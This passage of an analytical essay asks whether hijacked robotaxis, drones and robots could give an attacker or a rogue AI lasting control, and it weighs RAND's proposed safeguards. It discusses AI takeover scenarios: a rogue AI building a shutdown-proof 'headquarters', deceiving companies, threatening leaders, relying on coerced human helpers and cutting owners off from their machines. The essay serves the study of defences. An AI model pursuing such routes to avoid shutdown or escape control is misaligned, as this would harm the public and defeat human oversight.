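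This reasoning might fail in a scenario like the second half of the RAND exercise, where AI agents have spread so widely that one group thought they would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. All four groups thought the country might be unable to recover critical infrastructure easily, and wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. RAND assumed this degree of spread for the exercise and did not estimate how likely it was. If it happened, the authorities might leave stalled cars in the streets for weeks because crews were busy restoring water and power.

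## Whether hijacked machines could outlast the loss of network access

Once an attacker uses a hijacked machine openly, defenders can cut off the access, the battery or tank can run empty, or people can remove the machine. A crash that disables it counts as removal. Control time is the shortest of these three periods, and effect time adds the recovery:

control time = min(time until access ends, time until energy runs out, time until removal)

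effect time = control time + recovery time

Both are counted from the first overt use, so earlier weeks of undetected access do not lengthen them.

Suppose an intruder stops 100 fully charged robotaxis in the road. The operator might cut the intruder's access after an hour, 20 towing crews might then need four hours to clear the cars, and the batteries could last 50 hours. The intruder would have control for one hour (the control time), and the blockage would last about five (the effect time). Doubling the battery size would change neither. Defenders can prevent lasting control if any one of the three periods is short.

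| Use | What usually ends control first | Control time | Effect time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking roads | The operator cuts access | About an hour | Hours, or days with thousands of vehicles |
| Ramming | The collision itself | Minutes | Permanent for the dead and some of the injured |
| Closing an airport | The drone's battery | Under an hour per flight | Under an hour to about a day |
| Covert surveillance | Discovery, or a routine update that removes the flaw | Months or years | Years |

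These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates based on accidents, airport closures, attacks by people and the Volkswagen exposure. For covert surveillance, the time runs from the break-in.

Only roadblocks and surveillance last long enough to be limited by the loss of network access. A ramming or a drone flight is usually over before anyone could cut the connection. Hijackers could keep control longest when using the machines for surveillance, the only use that exerts no force.

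### The case that borrowed force matters

An hour of control could still be very dangerous if the attacker had enough machines. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a hostile state or a rogue AI might exploit one flaw shared by many robots. They are thinking mainly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The robots would carry out the attacker's instructions "with intelligent autonomy", so the attacker would not need a remote driver for each one. Vermeer and colleagues add that robots, including self-driving vehicles and drones, far outnumber the American officials and soldiers who would have to respond.

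In the worst case, some hijacked machines would damage a region's infrastructure while others delayed the emergency services. People would stop trusting robots, and engineers would have to find every failure that had made the attack possible. Repairs could be slow if robots had already replaced many of the technicians who knew how to do the work.

The present danger is smaller than the number of robots suggests, because most consumer drones are switched off in storage and few vehicles can drive themselves. Also, much of the destruction in the scenario comes from explosives, which somebody would have to obtain and load. Vermeer and colleagues accept that robots will bring more benefit than risk in most settings. They worry most about future machines that combine mobility, skilful hands and enough computing power to run AGI on board.

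Confusion about who is attacking could make a short attack more harmful. Participants in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. They also feared that other states would exploit the crisis. A government might prepare for war with China when it needed China's help. But an operator can stop its own fleet without knowing who hijacked it, so confusion would probably prolong the political crisis more than it would prolong the attacker's control of the vehicles.

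The third reason for concern is that a short period of force might buy time for something more durable. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, set out how an AI might gain a lasting position in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumes that training the first AI with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

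10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for a year each. If so many copies worked together against humanity, Karnofsky argues, they could win without being cleverer than people.

He concedes that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers. The AIs would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without risk of shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them. The AIs might also deceive a company about what its servers were doing, or threaten political leaders. If people had already put AIs in charge of many drones and other military equipment, the AIs might be able to defend a piece of territory.

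Hijacked civilian vehicles play little part in this argument. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well most of the time while they wait for a real chance of winning, much as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Seizing a few thousand robotaxis for an evening looks like such an attack. He also describes his account of how AIs could avoid shutdown as speculative.

A few hours of disruption would be useful to an AI only if they helped it gain something it could keep. In that time it could gain mostly digital things, such as money, stolen data or copies of itself, and it could get these without vehicles. A headquarters with power, servers and staff would take much longer to set up than hijacked vehicles would last. Blocked roads might delay technicians on their way to a data centre, but the attack would also alert security staff everywhere, and many of them can work remotely.

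### The case that it ends with access

Sceptics argue that hijacked vehicles do not remove the weakness Gartzke saw in network attacks. Unlike soldiers, who can occupy a street, bring up supplies and respond when the enemy moves, a hijacked car gets no supplies and occupies the street only until a tow truck arrives.

The AI also depends on people. In a post on the risk of AI killing everyone, AI Impacts, a research group, notes that data centres need electricity from power stations that people run and spare parts that people make. Their specialised processors last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and engineers have never written down much of the necessary knowledge. An AI that killed everyone would therefore probably stop running eventually. By the same reasoning, an AI that crippled a region's power and transport might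 damage the data centres it was running on.

One reader replied that the post overstates the difficulty because it never tries to solve these problems as an AI would, and so misses obvious partial solutions. Processors that last five years would run nearly 900 times as long as a parked robotaxi's battery, so an AI could lose its vehicles long before its own supply chain became a problem.

Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND paper on robots, also studied whether AI could cause human extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he concludes that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, people it could persuade to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. A few days of disruption would be far easier to cause than extinction, but a hijacked fleet would not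 by itself give an AI human helpers or the ability to carry on without people, and its force would not last without them.

Overt force also gives governments a reason to act against the AI itself. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and deploying specialised AI against the rogue one. The first two would do enormous harm to ordinary people, so a government might hesitate long enough for the AI to survive. It would have much less reason to hesitate over grounding a robotaxi fleet, so the AI could lose its vehicles even if no government was willing to attack its servers.

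The sceptical case is strong for today's vehicles, but it assumes they will keep depending on the attacker's connection and on their owners. An AI might try to end that dependence in several ways.

### Driving on without a link

A self-driving car does not need a constant network connection to drive. In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told the Financial Times that its cars communicated with the outside world only when they needed to, so hackers had no continuous connection to exploit. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory for robot safety, note that part of a robot's AI has to run on board because movement requires very fast reactions. A hijacked car might therefore keep following its last instructions after defenders cut its network connection.

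As of 2026, some self-driving cars can drive without a network link, but operators decide what their cars do when they lose contact. The robotaxis in Wuhan stopped when they lost contact. To keep such cars moving, an intruder would have to change the driving software, and there is no public record of anyone doing this to a robotaxi fleet. Some drones can finish a preset route without a radio link, but they have to land when their batteries run low.

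A car that kept driving after losing its connection would also have only the instructions it had already received. It could steer around a parked van, but the attacker could not reroute it when police closed the road ahead. The AI could adapt only if it ran on the car's own computer. Today's most capable models run on data-centre hardware, and a server with eight AI processors can draw about 10 kW. Even if the server fit in the car, it would drain a 75 kWh battery in about seven and a half hours with the car parked. Smaller models need far less power and could handle simpler decisions, so this obstacle will shrink as models become more efficient.

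If control no longer depended on the network, it would last until crews removed the car or its battery ran out. A roadblock might then last several hours instead of one, or about two days if nobody came to clear it.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning AGI from the systems that control mobile robots, vehicles and drones, and instead using narrower AI built for navigation and particular tasks. They would let AGI write or download a robot's control software only with human authorisation and supervision. They also suggest giving each machine only the computing power it needs, since a robot that cannot run a large model is less useful to a rogue AI.

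They would also require receivers for local radio transmitters, whose signals could direct a machine away from a place or to a safe spot to shut down. California's electronic notices to robotaxis pass through the operator's systems, but a local transmitter could reach a car that no longer responded to its operator. But altered software might keep the car from responding to the signal unless the receiver could stop the car by itself. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* (2026) calls for safeguards of that kind, with hardware limits and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI.

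DJI, the largest drone maker, has instead loosened its software limits on where drones can fly. It long blocked them from entering restricted areas around airports, but in January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

### Locking owners out of their own machines

If an intruder could stop a machine from accepting its owner's commands and updates, the owner could not recall or repair it remotely. Criminals did a limited version of this when they took over Li Auto drivers' accounts in Russia.

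Locking an operator out of a whole fleet would be much harder. Manufacturers commonly sign their updates with a secret digital key, and the vehicle rejects software without a valid signature. An intruder would have to defeat that protection and then keep the company from undoing the change. No such lockout is publicly known as of December 2026.

An attacker who locked owners out of their vehicles would not necessarily keep control of them. If a mobile phone company blocked the vehicles' data, as Sprint did for the Jeeps, neither the owners nor the attacker could send them commands. The vehicles would follow their last instructions or stop, and crews could still tow them.

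Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots receive updates only while stationary and connected by cable to an authorised charging station. This would stop an intruder from replacing a vehicle's software by radio while it was on the road. But someone who had corrupted the update at its source could still deliver it through the cable a few hours later.

The rule would also slow down legitimate repairs. A robotaxi that charges every day would wait at most about a day for an urgent patch. A petrol car never visits a charging station, so its owner might have to take it to a dealer, and many owners would not bother.

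Vermeer and colleagues would also ban machines from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, though passengers could still use the internet through a system separate from the vehicle's own. An encrypted channel would let authorised people steer a malfunctioning or hijacked robot away from danger. To help against a lockout, the channel would have to be separate from the systems the intruder had broken into, so that the intruder could not disable it.

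### Damage that remains and threats that pay

Deaths and destroyed buildings remain after an attacker loses access to the vehicles that caused them. Physical damage is the surest way for the effects of a hijacking to outlast it, and ordinary cars can already cause such damage. But damage doesn't leave the attacker in control of any machines, so it would help a misaligned AI only if the damage itself served the AI's goals or stopped people from interfering for long enough.

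Alt and colleagues argue that people lose the practical knowledge to do a job, or even supervise it, after machines take it over. Cities that automate their tow trucks and road repairs over the coming years might therefore recover more slowly from an attack on their machines than cities that still employ experienced crews.

RAND proposes several ways to limit the damage a machine can do no matter who controls it, including capping speed and strength for some uses, barring robots from certain areas, and banning weapons on civilian robots. A speed cap suits a delivery robot on a pavement much better than a robotaxi, which has to keep up with traffic.

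Attackers might use threats to turn a brief attack into a lasting gain. Criminals have already extorted money by disrupting infrastructure through a network. In May 2021 hackers locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million within roughly a day. It restarted the pipeline after five days, and in June the US Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom.

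An AI would need more than money to secure a place safe from shutdown. Cold Takes suggests threats against political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. A leader who gave in during an attack could break the promise once the vehicles were off the road, so only an irreversible concession, such as releasing secret data, would be of much use. The threat would also weaken as operators grounded their fleets. A government would have to believe both that the attacker could strike again and that giving in would prevent another attack. Gartzke's point about losing a capability by proving it also applies here.

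RAND's suggested status beacon might make bluffing harder. Each machine would broadcast its location and condition to nearby people and robots, and might also report them to authorised controllers. Similarly, American rules already require most registered drones to broadcast their identity and position, and the FAA began enforcing this in March 2024. But a hijacked machine could send false information, so officials could not rely on the beacon alone.

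### Help from people

People could charge the vehicles, repair them and move them out of sight. They might help knowingly, under threat or without understanding what they were part of. The main difficulty would be keeping the work secret, as it would be with hiring couriers to plug in hijacked cars.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy Lee discuss a much larger version of this dependence. They ask when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to keep them running, including workers in power stations, mines and chip factories. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could become very important to an AI takeover.

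Lee can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told. He thinks this could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can replace those people, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

A hijacked fleet would need far fewer human helpers than the whole AI industry does. A few dozen people could probably keep 100 cars charged and repaired if they had a safe place to work. But an AI with dozens of reliable helpers and some money could buy or rent vehicles through them, and would have little reason to keep stolen ones. It would then no longer depend on a robotaxi company's fleet, so shutting down the company would not stop it.

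Help from people is therefore the most practical way out of this dependence in 2026, but it also makes hijacking least necessary. RAND's technical proposals do little to prevent such help, although Vermeer and colleagues recommend physical security against tampering, which would make it harder for helpers to remove a robot's safety features. Police and banks would be responsible for detecting the helpers.

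### Robots that maintain other robots

Robots could in principle take over the work of depot staff and mechanics. To do so, they would need skilful hands, spare parts, electricity and the ability to deal with unexpected damage. Robots in 2026 do parts of this work, in factories that people have set up for them.

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, opened a factory in September that it describes as "robots building robots". The factory is designed to make 10,000 robots a year, according to *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026). UBTECH's own robots unload, stack and carry materials, while final assembly relies on robotic arms, driverless carts, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. Because such manipulators normally help human workers lift heavy parts, the slogan probably overstates how much of the work robots do alone.

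A month later, the German manufacturer Schaeffler opened a plant in Taicang, China, where humanoid robots assemble joints for new robots, according to WATTBA's *In deze Chinese fabriek bouwen mensachtige robots onderdelen voor nieuwe robots* (2026). Assembling robot joints is closer to self-reproduction than carrying boxes is, but putting identical parts together at a workbench is much easier than finding out why a crashed robotaxi won't start.

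Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon robots will manage such work. Cotra thinks that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and that software limits robots more than their bodies do. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. He says that a hand as sensitive as a human one is hard to build, and that prototypes run for an hour or two and need repair after a few days. He expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest.

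In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls machines "adequate" in a sector when they can produce anything there without people, however slowly. Robotaxi fleets are not yet adequate at their own upkeep by this standard, because they need depot staff to plug them in. Lee's remaining few per cent could matter just as much, since a fleet that can do everything except replace a punctured tyre will gradually stop working.

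*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that rate, a factory's annual output would grow from 10,000 robots to about 10 million in a decade. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI-directed human labour to come first, followed by autonomous robot factories. Growth over years could not help a hijacked fleet that needed charging by the next morning, but it would matter greatly to an AI that people still allowed to run factories.

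Hijacked repair robots would not make a hijacked fleet independent either, because their owner could cut off their network access and electricity in the same way. The fleet would become independent only if the AI also controlled the building, the power supply and the source of spare parts, which would amount to the headquarters Karnofsky describes.

The most relevant RAND proposals would limit how general a robot can be. These borrow the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, under which a system has only the features its job requires. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Vermeer and colleagues would also consider banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials.

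### The price of RAND's safeguards

Vermeer and colleagues say that few, if any, of these restrictions would have no economic cost. The same strength, mobility and general skill that make a robot dangerous in an attacker's hands make it useful to its owner. They expect outright bans to be justified only for the riskiest combinations of abilities and settings. Inspectors would struggle to check so many machines, malicious builders would ignore the rules, and some honest companies would follow the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose. According to the World Economic Forum, robot makers already face more than 30 safety and cybersecurity standards, most of them written for predictable machines without AI.

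Remote shutdown is a harder problem, because the connection that lets an owner stop a machine may also let an intruder in. Alt and colleagues warn that permanent links to robot fleets create security and privacy risks. Without such links, though, staff might have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to switch the robots off. RAND's encrypted channel for authorised controllers is a compromise, but if one channel reached every brand of vehicle, a flaw in it would be the kind of shared weakness that worries Vermeer and colleagues. Separate channels for each fleet would limit the damage from a break-in but slow a national shutdown.

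A hand-operated switch on the outside of each vehicle would avoid this problem, because an intruder could not reach it through the network. But someone would have to go to every car, which could take about as long as moving each one to the kerb. Pranksters could also misuse a switch that was too easy to find.
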